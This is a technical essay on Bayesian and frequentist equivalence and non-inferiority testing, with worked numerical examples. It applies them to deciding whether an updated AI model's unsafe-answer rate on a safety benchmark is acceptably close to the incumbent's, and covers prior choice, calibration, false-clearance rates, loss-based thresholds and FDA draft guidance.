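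Another Bayesian method uses the posterior without calculating a Bayes factor. A 95% *credible interval* is a range that contains δ with a posterior probability of 95%. The analyst finds the shortest such interval, called the *highest density interval*, and compares it with the null region, which this literature calls the *region of practical equivalence* (ROPE). The analyst accepts equivalence if the interval lies wholly inside the region, rejects it if the interval lies wholly outside, and otherwise leaves the question undecided. *Decisions about equivalence* (2023) treats this rule, TOST and the Bayes factor as three separate approaches to the same problem.

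With τ = 1, the interval for the 2,000 prompts runs from −0.284 to +0.999 points, which is barely inside the equivalence range, so the rule accepts equivalence. With τ = 5 or τ = 20, the upper end is 1.08 and the result is undecided. Widening the prior therefore changes the result under this rule from equivalent to undecided, while raising the Bayes factor from 18 to 555. The interval moves because a narrow prior centred on zero pulls the estimate towards zero more than a wide one does. With a very wide prior, the credible interval matches the ordinary 95% confidence interval, so the rule gives the same verdict as TOST at the 2.5% level.

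Liao and colleagues object that an interval extending slightly beyond the region gets the same "undecided" verdict as one lying half outside it. They would instead report the posterior probability of equivalence and accept equivalence when it exceeds 95%. The candidate passes this test with all three prior scales, with probabilities of 97.5%, 95.9% and 95.8%. This rule is more lenient than the interval rule because the whole remaining 5% may lie beyond one end of the region, whereas a 95% interval with a normal posterior leaves 2.5% on each side.

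AI researchers already use a similar rule. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026), which compares methods for detecting and controlling features inside language models, treats differences within ±0.01 on each score as negligible. It uses the software package autorank to estimate the posterior probabilities that the first method is better, that the second is better and that they are practically equivalent. The comparison stays unresolved unless one of these probabilities exceeds 95%. The analysis counts each combination of model and task as a single observation.

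For a safety release, the rule's advantage is that it gives the developer a probability they can use directly. But as with any posterior probability, a narrow enough prior can produce a pass without any data. With τ = 0.5, the prior probability of equivalence already exceeds 95%.

### The one-sided factor for non-inferiority

The Bayes factor for non-inferiority uses the same ratio, with the probability of a δ below 1 point in place of the probability of a δ between −1 and +1:

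| Prior scale in points | Prior probability of non-inferiority | Posterior probability of non-inferiority | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 97.5% | 7.4 |
| 5 | 57.9% | 95.9% | 17 |
| 20 | 52.0% | 95.8% | 21 |

The posterior probabilities match those for equivalence because the data almost rule out an improvement of more than 1 point. The Bayes factors are much smaller, and they level off as the prior widens. Both hypotheses now cover an unbounded range, one towards large improvements and the other towards large regressions, so a wider prior worsens their predictions at nearly the same rate. The prior's share below +1 approaches one half, so the prior odds approach 1 and the Bayes factor approaches the posterior odds.

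Those posterior odds have a familiar limit. With a very wide prior, the posterior probability of non-inferiority is one minus the p-value of the non-inferiority test, so

limiting Bayes factor = (1 − p) / p

For the candidate, p is 0.042 and the limit is about 23. A candidate that just passes the test at the 2.5% level would have a limit of 39. At the other extreme, as τ shrinks towards zero, the candidate's factor approaches 2.3, the Bayes factor for a difference of zero against a regression of exactly 1 point. Every normal prior centred on zero therefore gives the candidate a factor between 2.3 and 23. The two-sided factor has a lower limit of about 4.6 and no upper limit.

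The one-sided factor also handles the observed regression of 0.9 points better. With τ = 20 it is 1.5, whereas the two-sided factor was 38. With τ = 1 it is 0.5, which is weak evidence against the candidate. No prior scale can raise the one-sided factor above 1.6.

Van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues applied a one-sided Bayes factor to similar data from a medical trial, deaths within 90 days among patients with pneumonia. The trial tested whether one antibiotic alone was non-inferior to two more complex treatments, with a margin of 3 percentage points. The death rate was 9.0% for the single antibiotic, 11.1% for the first alternative and 8.8% for the second. The Bayes factor for non-inferiority was about 1,308 in the first comparison and 39 in the second. Support was still strong in the second comparison, even though the single antibiotic had a slightly higher observed death rate, because the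 difference of 0.2 points was far below the margin.

These figures come from comparing each side of the margin with the exact value at the margin, then multiplying the two Bayes factors. The result equals the posterior odds divided by the prior odds.

The developer must choose the direction of the test before seeing the results. In another reanalysis, van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues used a trial on infants with a lung infection, which compared inhalations given on a fixed schedule with inhalations given on demand. The Bayes factor was 31 in favour of "no difference" over "the fixed schedule is better", but 2.2 in favour of "there is some difference" over "no difference". The first factor was so large because the data favoured treatment on demand and therefore fitted the one-sided alternative poorly. A developer who chose the direction after seeing the results could pick an alternative that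 the data had already made implausible.

### Building the prior from earlier updates

A developer who has updated a model several times already has evidence about how much its unsafe rate tends to change. Suppose eight earlier updates, tested on this benchmark, produced observed differences of −0.6, +0.3, −1.1, +0.8, +0.1, −0.4, +1.3 and −0.2 points, each with a standard error of 0.35. These vary more than the true differences did, because they include measurement error. For a prior centred on zero, the developer can subtract that error:

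τ² = average squared observed difference − SE² = 0.525 − 0.1225 ≈ 0.40

This gives a prior scale of about 0.63 points. With that scale, the Bayes factor for the candidate's equivalence is 11, the posterior probability of equivalence is 98.9%, and the one-sided Bayes factor is 5.3.

Eight updates give only a rough estimate of τ. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 1.34 points, and over that interval the two-sided Bayes factor ranges from 7 to 26. That range is much narrower than 18 to 555, so even a short history of updates is more useful than a guess.

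The history must include candidates that failed their safety tests and never reached users. If the developer counts only released versions, τ will be too small, because the developer has already rejected the candidates with the worst regressions. The past updates should also resemble the present one. The effects of minor adjustments to a model's tone are of little use for predicting what happens when the developer replaces its safety training.

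Even a complete history can miss a rare failure. The developer could allow for one by using a mixture of two normal distributions, for instance with 90% of the weight on one with a scale of 0.63 and 10% on one with a scale of 5. For the candidate, this leaves the posterior probability of equivalence at almost 99% but raises the Bayes factor from 11 to 19. The more cautious prior makes the evidence look stronger for the same reason a wider prior does, which is another reason not to report the Bayes factor alone.

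Drug regulators have begun to set rules for this use of past data. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a summary of the agency's draft guidance, covers "borrowing" data from previous trials, as well as how to choose success criteria and evaluate a trial's error rates. According to *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, sponsors must clearly justify how they use the earlier data and show that doing so will not bias the results.

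The people who trained the candidate model are poorly placed to set the prior, because they probably want it to do well and may have seen early results. A safety team or an outside reviewer could base the prior on the update history and record it with the margin before the candidate runs on the benchmark. The record should describe the full distribution and the updates used to set it, because "a weakly informative prior" could mean a scale of 1 point or 20.

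### Reporting sensitivity to the prior

Van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues consider it wise to repeat an analysis under different modelling choices when the prior is informed by earlier experience. Gallistel, in *The Importance of Proving the Null*, suggests a more systematic check that calculates the odds on the null hypothesis as a function of how vague the alternative is. If the odds stay above 1 and approach 1 as the largest effect the alternative allows shrinks to zero, the data favour the null over every vaguer alternative.

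This check, adapted to normal priors, shows how little the 2,000 prompts support a difference of exactly zero. The Bayes factor for zero falls to 0.98 at a prior scale of 0.2 points, so at that scale the data very slightly favour a small difference over none. The Bayes factor for a difference within the margin never falls below 4.6. A developer could therefore report that the evidence favours equivalence under every normal prior centred on zero, although the strength of that evidence depends heavily on the scale.

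A release report could give one main result from the agreed prior, then a small table that includes results from a narrower and a wider prior. For the candidate, the main result with τ = 0.63 would be a one-sided Bayes factor of 5.3 and a posterior probability of non-inferiority of 98.9%. With τ = 5, these become 17 and 95.9%. If the developer would release the model under one prior but not the other, the benchmark data aren't enough to decide, and testing more prompts would help more than arguing further about the prior.

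The margin deserves the same treatment. Liao and colleagues reanalysed 22 trials of beta-blockers after heart attacks, measuring the effect on deaths as a log odds ratio. The data favoured a non-negligible effect by 36 to 1 with a margin of 0.1 and by 4.4 to 1 with a margin of 0.2, but favoured a negligible effect by 2.4 to 1 with a margin of 0.3. Part of this change came from the prior, because they set its scale to 1.5 times the margin. A developer who scales the prior this way should say so, since readers who try a different margin will also be changing the prior.

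### Exact calculations when unsafe answers are few

As with confidence intervals, the normal formulas wrongly imply certainty when no prompts are discordant. The developer can instead model the counts directly.

Each prompt falls into one of three groups: only the candidate's answer is unsafe, only the incumbent's is, or the two versions behave alike. A Dirichlet distribution is a standard prior for the true shares of prompts in these groups. Its parameters work like counts from earlier prompts, so we update it by adding the new counts. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses this model for language model evaluations and allows the prior to include evidence from earlier tests when this is justified.

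Suppose the developer chooses prior parameters of 3, 3 and 234, which give δ a standard deviation of about 1 point. Adding the counts from the 2,000 prompts (28, 20 and 1,952) gives posterior parameters of 31, 23 and 2,186. A computer draws many sets of shares from the prior and from the posterior, subtracts the incumbent's share from the candidate's in each draw, and counts how often the result lies between −1 and +1 points. The probability of equivalence rises from 71% to 97%, which gives a Bayes factor of about 15. The normal formulas gave a similar value, 18, and the gap is mostly due to the different shape of the prior.

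With no disagreements on 200 prompts, the same prior gives a 92% posterior probability of equivalence and a Bayes factor of only 5. This small benchmark provides some evidence of equivalence, but the result is far from the certainty that the normal formulas implied.

The prior matters even more here than in large samples. A developer might try to be neutral by treating every possible split between the four outcomes in the original table as equally likely. Under this prior, δ has a standard deviation of 32 points and the probability of equivalence is 3%. The Bayes factor is then about 219 for the 200 prompts and 685 for the 2,000 prompts. Exact arithmetic removes the error of the normal approximation, but it doesn't correct an unreasonable prior, and it still assumes that the prompts are independent.

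### Software

For models with no simple formula, Liao and colleagues recommend general Bayesian programs such as Stan and JAGS, which draw samples from the posterior. The analyst counts the draws inside and outside the null region to get the posterior odds, then divides them by the prior odds. This also works for hierarchical models, and the analyst doesn't have to write special software for each Bayes factor.

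Linde and van Ravenzwaaij wrote baymedr, an R package with a web version for people who do not program. Its function `equiv_bf()` calculates the equivalence factor, and `infer_bf()` calculates the non-inferiority factor. The package is designed for continuous outcomes in two independent groups, so entering the two unsafe rates would ignore the pairing. Two defaults also need attention. Unless the user sets an interval, `equiv_bf()` tests for a difference of exactly zero. The default prior is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, with half of its probability within 0.71 standard deviations of zero.

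That scale comes from research where effects of half a standard deviation are common. The paired scores on the 2,000 prompts have a standard deviation of 15.5 points, so the same prior would imply a 50% chance that an update changes the unsafe rate by more than 11 points. The two-sided Bayes factor under this prior would be about 380. Users can change the scale with the `prior_scale` argument, and Linde and van Ravenzwaaij encourage more informed priors when relevant knowledge is available.

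The free program JASP offers a similar analysis through menus. Bayesian Spectacles' *Concerns About the Default Cauchy Are Often Exaggerated* describes JASP's "Equivalence T-Test" module, where the user enters the equivalence region and can display the prior and posterior probability that the difference lies inside it. The R package BayesFactor also accepts an interval, but its t-test function returns two Bayes factors, one comparing the inside of the interval with a difference of exactly zero and the other comparing the outside with zero. Dividing the first by the second gives the Bayes factor for equivalence.

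## Checking how often each test clears a model that has regressed

TOST's significance level caps how often it clears a model that has regressed. If a developer instead releases a model whenever the Bayes factor is at least 10, the false-clearance rate has to be calculated separately. Researchers who have done this disagree about what the results mean.

### The case for the Bayes factor in small samples

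*Decisions about equivalence*, by Maximilian Linde and four co-authors, compared three rules for declaring two groups equivalent: TOST at the 5% level, the credible-interval rule with a 95% interval, and the Bayes factor for a null region with a threshold of 3 or 10. According to the team's own summary, Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint*, each simulated group had 50, 100, 250 or 500 members, and the true difference between the groups ranged from 0 to 0.5 standard deviations. The margin was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and the Bayesian methods used Cauchy priors of three widths.

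In the smaller samples, TOST and the credible-interval rule never declared equivalence, for the same reason that TOST failed on 500 prompts. With 100 members per group, the 90% confidence interval extends 0.23 standard deviations each way, so it cannot fit inside a margin of 0.2. With 250 members it can fit, but two identical groups would still pass only about 45% of the time. The Bayes factor did declare equivalence in small samples. It had more power than the other two rules but also more false positives, meaning it more often declared equivalence when the true difference was at least as large as the margin.

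The team concluded that the Bayes factor was the best choice, especially when data are scarce. They also liked its "more balanced decisions" when the true difference equals the margin, where they thought a rule should declare equivalence about half the time. That standard makes sense for a classifier meant to be right as often as possible, but it is a poor one for a safety release because it would clear about half of the candidates whose regression equals the margin.

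### The same study with equal error rates

Campbell and Gustafson suspected that the Bayes factor got its power from a looser threshold. Any test gains power if it is allowed more false positives, as TOST would at a 30% significance level. They therefore *calibrated* the Bayesian rules, adjusting them for each sample size, margin and prior until they declared equivalence in exactly 5% of datasets when the true difference equalled the margin. They then repeated the whole study with the calibrated rules and added the folded-normal test, simulating 25,000 datasets for each of 1,836 combinations of settings.

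The calibrated Bayes factor, the calibrated credible-interval rule and the folded-normal test had almost identical power at every sample size, margin and true difference. Only TOST had lower power, and only in small samples. The width of the prior made no visible difference after calibration. The first three tests agreed just as closely when calibrated to 50% instead of 5% to match the original team's idea of balance.

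The result is less surprising once we notice that, for a given sample size, margin and standard deviation, each rule declares equivalence when the observed difference is smaller than some cut-off. Changing the prior or the threshold only moves that cut-off, and fixing the false-positive rate determines its value.

Keeping the Bayes factor's false positive rate at 5% required thresholds from 4.0 to 196.2, with higher thresholds for wider priors and larger samples. No single threshold, such as 10, would have worked in every setting. At the usual thresholds of 3 and 10, the false positive rate in the original study exceeded 60% in some settings with a margin of 0.1. Even with a factor of 10, equivalence can remain unlikely if the prior gives it little probability. The widest prior put only 4.5% of its probability between −0.1 and +0.1, so a factor of 10 raised the probability of equivalence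 to only 32%.

The credible-interval rule had the opposite problem. With the standard 95% interval, its false-positive rate was well below 5%, and calibrating it required intervals between 34% and 94%.

### The reply, and an older objection

*Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests* (Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues, 2024) replied that the calibrated results "have little bearing on how these approaches are used in practice". It acknowledges that at typical thresholds the Bayes factor has higher power and a higher false-positive rate.

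This is a fair description of practice, since psychologists who use Bayes factors usually use cut-offs of 3 or 10, and hardly anyone requires 196. But it is a weak defence of the original recommendation, because users who follow this practice get the high false-positive rates. The first study showed that an uncalibrated Bayes factor can support equivalence where TOST cannot. Campbell and Gustafson showed that this advantage comes from accepting more false positives, since it disappears when the error rates are equal. Their simulations covered only normally distributed data from two groups, but the argument about cut-offs also applies to the 2,000 prompts as long as the normal approximation is good.

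Some Bayesians object to calibration in principle. Hoijtink, van Kooten and Hulsker urged psychologists to evaluate and use the error rates of Bayes factors, and proposed choosing the prior to control them. *Calibrated Bayes Factors Should Not Be Used* (2016) argues that this method amounts to a simple significance test and produces Bayes factors that nobody can interpret. The objection about interpretation is sound when the analyst adjusts the prior, because the prior should describe which differences are plausible. It does not apply when the analyst adjusts only the threshold, as Campbell and Gustafson did, because the Bayes factor keeps its meaning and the developer just requires more evidence before acting.

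The first complaint is correct either way, because a calibrated release rule is a significance test. That seems acceptable for a safety release. Mayo (2025), a frequentist critic of Bayes factor tests, argues that ignoring error probabilities has serious consequences when researchers try to tell genuine effects from spurious ones. A developer can publish the Bayes factor as a measure of evidence and still use a calibrated threshold to decide whether to release the model.

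### Allowing an undecided result

Both simulation studies grouped together every result other than "equivalent", although a Bayes factor can also be evidence that the difference is too large to ignore. Göppert, Meyen and Franz reran the simulations in *Allowing for Indecisive Outcomes* with three outcomes: equivalent, not equivalent and undecided. They also added a rule that sorts results into these outcomes by comparing an ordinary confidence interval with the null region, as Dale recommends.

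They again found that the Bayes factor had the most power to detect equivalence, and that the other methods could match it with different thresholds. Their new finding was that the Bayes factor left more results undecided when the groups really differed by more than the margin than when they were equivalent. Groups that should have failed often received no verdict, so the method as a whole favoured equivalence, a bias the two interval rules did not have. Making both thresholds stricter together, for example from 3 and 1/3 to 10 and 1/10, could not remove this bias.

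The group's *Comparing hypothesis tests using regions of support* (2024) found the bias again with a different analysis, which maps the true differences that most often lead to each verdict. Their *Comparing Frequentist and Bayesian Hypothesis Tests Using Regions of Decision* repeats the finding and suggests that the interval rules may be preferable.

### False clearance on the 2,000 prompts

The same calculation is possible for the release test. Suppose a candidate's true regression is exactly 1 point, equal to the margin, and the standard error is 0.35 points as before. The developer clears the candidate if the Bayes factor is at least 10:

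| Prior scale in points | Largest observed regression that passes, two-sided factor | False clearance, two-sided factor | False clearance, one-sided factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 7% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.87 | 35% | 7% |
| 20 | 1.19 | 71% | 8% |

TOST at the 5% level passes observed regressions of up to 0.43 points. The two-sided Bayes factor with a prior scale of 20 passes a candidate that did 1.19 points worse on the benchmark, which is beyond the margin. A Bayes factor of 10 raises that prior's 4% probability of equivalence to only 29%, so the developer would be releasing a model that is probably unacceptable by their own analysis.

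With the realistic prior scale of 0.63 points, which came from the eight earlier updates, the conventional threshold of 10 gives false-clearance rates of about 4.6% for the two-sided factor and 2.3% for the one-sided one. These rates are tolerable, but only by luck, since a threshold of 3 with the same prior would clear 13% of such candidates on the two-sided factor.

The one-sided factor is much safer because it levels off at (1 − p) / p as the prior widens. A factor of 10 then corresponds to a non-inferiority p-value of 1/11, so the false-clearance rate approaches 9.1%, which is still almost four times the usual 2.5%.

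The bias that Göppert and colleagues describe also appears in these numbers. Suppose the developer rejects the candidate if the two-sided factor is 1/10 or less and calls anything in between undecided. With a prior scale of 5, a candidate with a 1-point regression passes 35% of the time and fails 2% of the time. Passing is easier than failing because the prior gives equivalence only a 16% probability. A factor of 10 therefore needs only a 65% posterior probability of equivalence, while a factor of 1/10 needs a 98% posterior probability of non-equivalence. With a prior scale of 1, the same candidate passes 7% of the time and fails 9%, so the bias almost vanishes. It also vanishes with the one-sided factor, because its prior odds stay close to 1 when the prior is wide.

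#### What calibration does to the verdict

For a normal prior, the developer can find the calibrated threshold without simulation, by calculating the Bayes factor for the largest observed regression that the frequentist test would pass. At the 5% level this is

1 − 1.645 × 0.346 ≈ 0.43 points

and at the 2.5% level it is 0.32 points. Mariani, Golchi and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist-calibrated Bayesian group sequential design with dynamic borrowing*, prove the matching result for one-sided tests based on posterior odds. The threshold depends on the prior in such a way that the prior's effect cancels out, and the Bayesian rule makes exactly the same decisions as the frequentist test. The candidate's results are:

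| Factor and prior scale | Candidate's Bayes factor | Threshold for 5% false clearance | Threshold for 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided, 1 | 18 | 15 | 31 |
| Two-sided, 5 | 125 | 103 | 211 |
| Two-sided, 20 | 555 | 458 | 938 |
| One-sided, 1 | 7.4 | 6.1 | 13 |
| One-sided, 5 | 17 | 14 | 29 |
| One-sided, 20 | 21 | 18 | 36 |

In every row, the candidate passes at the 5% level and fails at the 2.5% level, as it did with TOST. The candidate can pass with a Bayes factor of 7.4 and fail with one of 555.

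Because the prior cancels out, calibration also removes any benefit from a good one. Mariani and colleagues offer an alternative that preserves this benefit. The analyst sets the threshold on the posterior odds as if the prior were flat, then keeps that threshold after adding real prior information. For the 2.5% level, the threshold is 0.975 / 0.025, or 39 to 1. With the prior from the eight updates, the candidate's posterior odds of non-inferiority are about 87 to 1, so it would pass.

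The prior pulls every result towards zero, so both safe and regressed candidates are more likely to pass. An equally safe candidate would pass 94% of the time instead of 82%, and one with a 1-point regression would pass 8.5% of the time instead of 2.5%. Mariani and colleagues accept more false positives to gain power, but their earlier data come from trials of the same treatments. An AI developer has less reason to do so, because the updates it most needs to catch are those that do not resemble earlier ones.

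### Error rates and the size of the benchmark

Calibration makes the two approaches agree on a benchmark of a given size. Campbell and Gustafson argue that they still differ in principle, but that the difference appears only when the sample size changes. A frequentist keeps the same error rate at every sample size, while a Bayesian lets it vary.

The contrast is sharpest in tests of a difference of exactly zero. An ordinary test at the 5% level always uses a cut-off of 1.96 standard errors. *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026) derives a Bayesian cut-off that grows with the number of observations n:

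cut-off = √(ln(πn / 2))

This threshold is about 2.2 standard errors for 100 observations and 3.1 for 10,000. With 10,000 observations, a result of 2.5 standard errors would therefore count against zero under the ordinary test but in favour of zero under the Bayesian one. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) discusses this conflict, which led many commentators to conclude that one of the two approaches must be wrong.

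With a null region of fixed width, the effect is milder. For a two-sided factor of at least 10, a prior scale of 1 point and a true regression of 1 point, the false-clearance rate is:

| Prompts | False clearance |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 7.2% |
| 2,000 | 7.3% |
| 20,000 | 5.5% |

On 500 prompts the largest possible factor is 5.4, so no candidate can pass. As the benchmark grows further, the rate settles at

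1 / (1 + threshold × prior odds of equivalence)

which is 4.4% for a prior scale of 1, 35% for a scale of 5 and 71% for a scale of 20. More prompts therefore do not correct the damage that a very wide prior does at the margin. They do help against regressions clearly beyond it. With a prior scale of 20, a candidate with a 1.5-point regression would pass 18% of the time on 2,000 prompts and almost never on 20,000.

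There is a good argument for lowering the error rate as the sample grows. A large benchmark provides enough data to reduce both false clearances and false rejections, but a test fixed at 5% uses the extra data only to pass more good candidates. With 20,000 prompts, a non-inferiority test at the 0.1% level would still pass about 99% of candidates with a tolerable regression of 0.4 points. Testing at 5% instead would pass almost no more of them, but would clear fifty times as many models whose regression equals the margin.

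But a developer can act on this argument without a Bayes factor, by choosing in advance a stricter significance level for a larger benchmark. A full Bayesian analysis would derive the threshold from the prior odds and how harmful each of the two mistakes would be. If the developer instead states a maximum false-clearance rate, outsiders can check it without first agreeing on which regressions were plausible.

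### Calibrating a threshold before the test

Drug regulators already ask for this kind of check. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that the FDA's draft guidance emphasises simulating how a Bayesian design would perform and, where appropriate, calibrating it to a traditional false-positive rate. The FDA may accept an uncalibrated design in specific contexts if the company justifies it with Bayesian measures of performance and a comprehensive set of scenarios.

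For a release test, the developer could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the margin, the prior, the number of prompts, the choice between the one-sided and two-sided factor, and the highest acceptable false-clearance rate.
2. Describe a candidate whose regression equals the margin. If 2.4% of prompts are discordant and the margin is 1 point, only the candidate fails on 1.7% of prompts and only the incumbent on 0.7%.
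3. Simulate 100,000 benchmarks of 2,000 prompts with these shares, and calculate the Bayes factor for each.
4. Set the threshold at the value that only 5% of the simulated factors exceed, or 2.5% for the stricter level.
5. Repeat this for other plausible shares of discordant prompts and keep the highest threshold.
6. Simulate candidates that are equally safe or slightly worse, to see how often acceptable updates would pass.

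Pawel and Held (2024), in *Closed-Form Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors*, distinguish two priors that are easy to confuse. The *analysis prior* goes into the Bayes factor, and the *design prior* describes the truth that the planner assumes when working out how the test will behave. In step 2 the design prior is a single value, a regression of exactly 1 point, even if the analysis prior covers a wide range. Pawel and Held's formulas give the probability of each test result without simulation, but they are for tests where the null hypothesis is one exact value rather than a region.

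Simulating the counts is slower than using the normal formulas but worthwhile, because when a bad candidate happens to give few unsafe answers, the estimated standard error is also smaller, and the result looks more certain than it is. In the example, a calculation from the counts gives the non-inferiority test at the 5% level a false-clearance rate of about 5.6%.

Step 5 matters because the developer does not know the true share of discordant prompts. According to *Rapid evaluation and calibration of Bayesian group sequential designs via conjugate-mixture semi-simulation* (2026), calibrated thresholds control the error rate only over the range of background values the analyst has checked, and the rate can peak away from the value assumed in planning. This happens with a two-sided threshold of 15 and a prior scale of 1, where the threshold was set by assuming that 2.4% of prompts are discordant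 but the false-clearance rate peaks at a different share. By the normal formulas, the rate is 4.6% if 1.4% of prompts are discordant, 5.1% if 3% are and 3.7% if 4.8% are.

With a small benchmark, the developer can calculate the false-positive rate exactly instead of simulating it. For a trial with 50 treated patients and 25 controls, *Qualify-Then-Borrow* (2026) lists all 1,326 possible pairs of response counts and adds up the probabilities of the pairs that would count as success. Requiring a posterior probability above 0.972 gave a false-positive rate of 2.25%. The next less strict cut-off, 0.970, gave 2.57%, just over the 2.5% limit. Because counts are whole numbers, the error rate moves in jumps, and the developer should use the least strict cut-off that stays below the limit. For 2,000 prompts there are about two million possible pairs of discordant counts, which a computer can still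 handle.

The simulation must also match the benchmark's structure. If the 2,000 prompts are 200 requests in ten wordings each, the developer should simulate the answers to each request as a group of ten related answers, or the threshold will be too low.

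## Turning the test result into a release decision

Once the developer calibrates the thresholds, the candidate passes at the 5% level and fails at 2.5%, whichever prior is used in the Bayes factor. Both levels are conventions and aren't based on how harmful it would be to release this particular model by mistake or to hold it back unnecessarily.

An uncalibrated Bayes factor measures how far the data should shift the developer's opinion of the candidate, but it does not account for the consequences of each mistake either. The developer's final opinion also depends on their opinion before the test, and how favourable it must be to justify a release depends on those consequences.

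### Adding the prior odds and the costs

Call the candidate acceptable if its difference from the incumbent is within the margin. The developer can make two mistakes. Keeping the incumbent when the candidate is acceptable causes a needless delay, and we can set the cost of that at 1. Releasing an unacceptable candidate is a false clearance, with a cost of k, so k is how many times worse a false clearance is than a needless delay. If P is the posterior probability that the candidate is acceptable, then

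expected cost of releasing = k × (1 − P)

expected cost of keeping the incumbent = P

Releasing is cheaper when P / (1 − P) is greater than k, in other words when the posterior odds exceed k. Posterior odds are the Bayes factor times the prior odds. If q is the prior probability of equivalence, the prior odds are q / (1 − q), and the rule becomes

release if Bayes factor > k × (1 − q) / q

With k = 20, the developer needs a posterior probability of at least 95.2%. With k = 100, it is 99.0%.

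The prior based on the eight earlier updates, with a scale of 0.63 points, gives equivalence a probability of 88.5%, or odds of 7.7 to 1. The Bayes factor must therefore exceed 20 / 7.7 = 2.6 if k is 20, and 100 / 7.7 = 13 if k is 100. The candidate's factor is 11, so the developer should release it in the first case and keep the incumbent in the second. Other priors lead to the same two decisions:

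| Prior scale in points | q | Candidate's Bayes factor | Threshold for k = 20 | Threshold for k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 88.5% | 11 | 2.6 | 13 |
| 1 | 68.3% | 18 | 9.3 | 46 |
| 5 | 15.9% | 125 | 106 | 531 |
| 20 | 4.0% | 555 | 481 | 2,408 |

A factor of 11 is more than enough in the first row when k is 20, but a factor of 125 is barely enough in the third. Releasing models whenever the evidence is "strong" on a verbal scale would therefore ignore q, the column that matters most. The rule works the same way for non-inferiority. With the prior from the eight updates, the candidate's factor of 5.3 falls between the one-sided thresholds of 1.2 and 6.1.

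Releasing has the lower expected loss as long as k is below the posterior odds. For the candidate, this break-even value is 87 with the prior from the eight updates, 39 with a scale of 1 point and about 23 with a very wide prior. If the developer publishes the value, readers can decide for themselves whether a false clearance would be more than 87 times as bad as a delay.

A significance level also implies a value of k. With a very wide prior, the posterior odds of non-inferiority are (1 − p) / p, so the rule is to release when p is below 1 / (k + 1). A 5% test then corresponds to k = 19, and a 2.5% test to k = 39.

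The prior from the eight updates suits a ninth update of the same kind. If the developer has replaced all of the safety training, it may be more honest to start from even odds. The threshold is then k, and the one-sided factor of 5.3 gives a posterior probability of only 84%, so the candidate fails at both values of k. A developer with milder doubts could keep the scale of 0.63 but centre the prior on a regression of half a point. The posterior odds are then about 34 to 1, so the candidate passes with k = 20 and fails with k = 100, as before.

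### What belongs in k

If the model receives a million harmful requests a month, a regression of 1.1 percentage points would add 11,000 unsafe answers each month until someone noticed and withdrew the model. A developer who monitors the model closely and can withdraw it within days therefore has a lower k than one who would take half a year. A developer who publishes the model's weights cannot withdraw the model at all.

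The rule uses the same k for a regression of 1.1 points as for one of 15, but the results on the 2,000 prompts practically rule out the larger one. If the candidate is unacceptable, its expected regression is about 1.1 points under the prior from the eight updates. The developer should therefore base k on the harm from a regression slightly beyond the margin. No choice of k addresses the risk of a disaster that the benchmark could not detect.

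The developer bears much of the cost of a delay, in lost sales and idle work, but most of the harm from a false clearance falls on other people. A commercial team therefore has a reason to underestimate k. A team that already knows the posterior odds are 87 to 1 can also easily persuade itself that k should be 80. Someone outside the product team should set k before the test and record it with the margin.

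A high k is less expensive than it looks. The following table gives the number of prompts at which an equally safe candidate has an 80% chance of release, with a 1-point margin, 2.4% discordant prompts and a very wide prior:

| k | Posterior probability needed | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95.2% | 1,500 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 2,400 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 3,700 |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 5,000 |

Raising k from 20 to 100 takes only about 900 more prompts, so if people in the company disagree about which value to use, running the larger test is probably quicker than settling the argument. The 99.99% posterior probability in the last row is believable only if the chance that the grader favours one version is also below one in ten thousand, and hardly any developer could show that.

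### Three kinds of success criterion in the FDA's draft

The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) also covers how a result should lead to a decision. It is for companies that want to base a trial's main conclusion on a Bayesian analysis. The draft is still labeled "Not for Implementation", and a final version would describe the agency's thinking without binding anyone.

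The draft gives no role to Bayes factors. The criteria it describes are mostly about the posterior probability that a drug's effect exceeds some minimum. For a model update, where lower is better, the same kind of criterion is

P(δ < m) > c

and the developer has to choose c. The draft describes three approaches.

In the first approach, the company calibrates the criterion to a type I error rate, usually 2.5% one-sided. In a non-inferiority trial, the margin determines the cut-off for the effect, and finding c is then "a computational problem only". The agency considers this approach suitable when the prior expresses a lack of relevant information, or when Bayesian methods are used mainly to run a complicated adaptive trial.

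The company can also read the posterior probability directly. If the prior accurately summarises what people knew before the trial, a 98% posterior probability that the drug works leaves a 2% chance that it does not, and the decision depends on whether 2% is small enough in the circumstances. This approach can suit analyses that draw on earlier data. The draft's example is Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* infection that the FDA approved in 2022. The main analysis of its final trial incorporated results from an earlier trial.

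The remaining approach weighs benefits against risks. In its simplest form, the company requires a larger minimum effect from a riskier drug. In its full form, it assigns one loss to approving an ineffective drug and another to rejecting an effective one, then picks the criterion that minimises the expected loss. With the two losses used above, this gives c = k / (k + 1). The draft covers this approach in only two short paragraphs and gives no values for the losses.

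The candidate's result depends on which approach the developer adopts:

| Criterion | Prior | c | P(δ < 1 point) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated to 2.5% | Very wide | 97.5% | 95.8% | Keep the incumbent |
| Direct reading, accepting a 2.5% risk | Eight updates | 97.5% | 98.9% | Release |
| Expected loss, k = 20 | Eight updates | 95.2% | 98.9% | Release |
| Expected loss, k = 100 | Eight updates | 99.0% | 98.9% | Keep the incumbent |

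The calibrated criterion and the direct reading use the same c, so they differ only in the prior. The agency asks companies to measure a prior's influence, for instance as an *effective sample size*, the number of patients who would supply as much information as the prior does. For the prior from the eight updates, that number is about 600 prompts. The developer is in effect adding 600 imaginary prompts, on which the two versions did equally well overall, to the 2,000 real ones. A reader can judge whether eight old updates deserve that much weight more easily than whether 0.63 points is a sensible scale.

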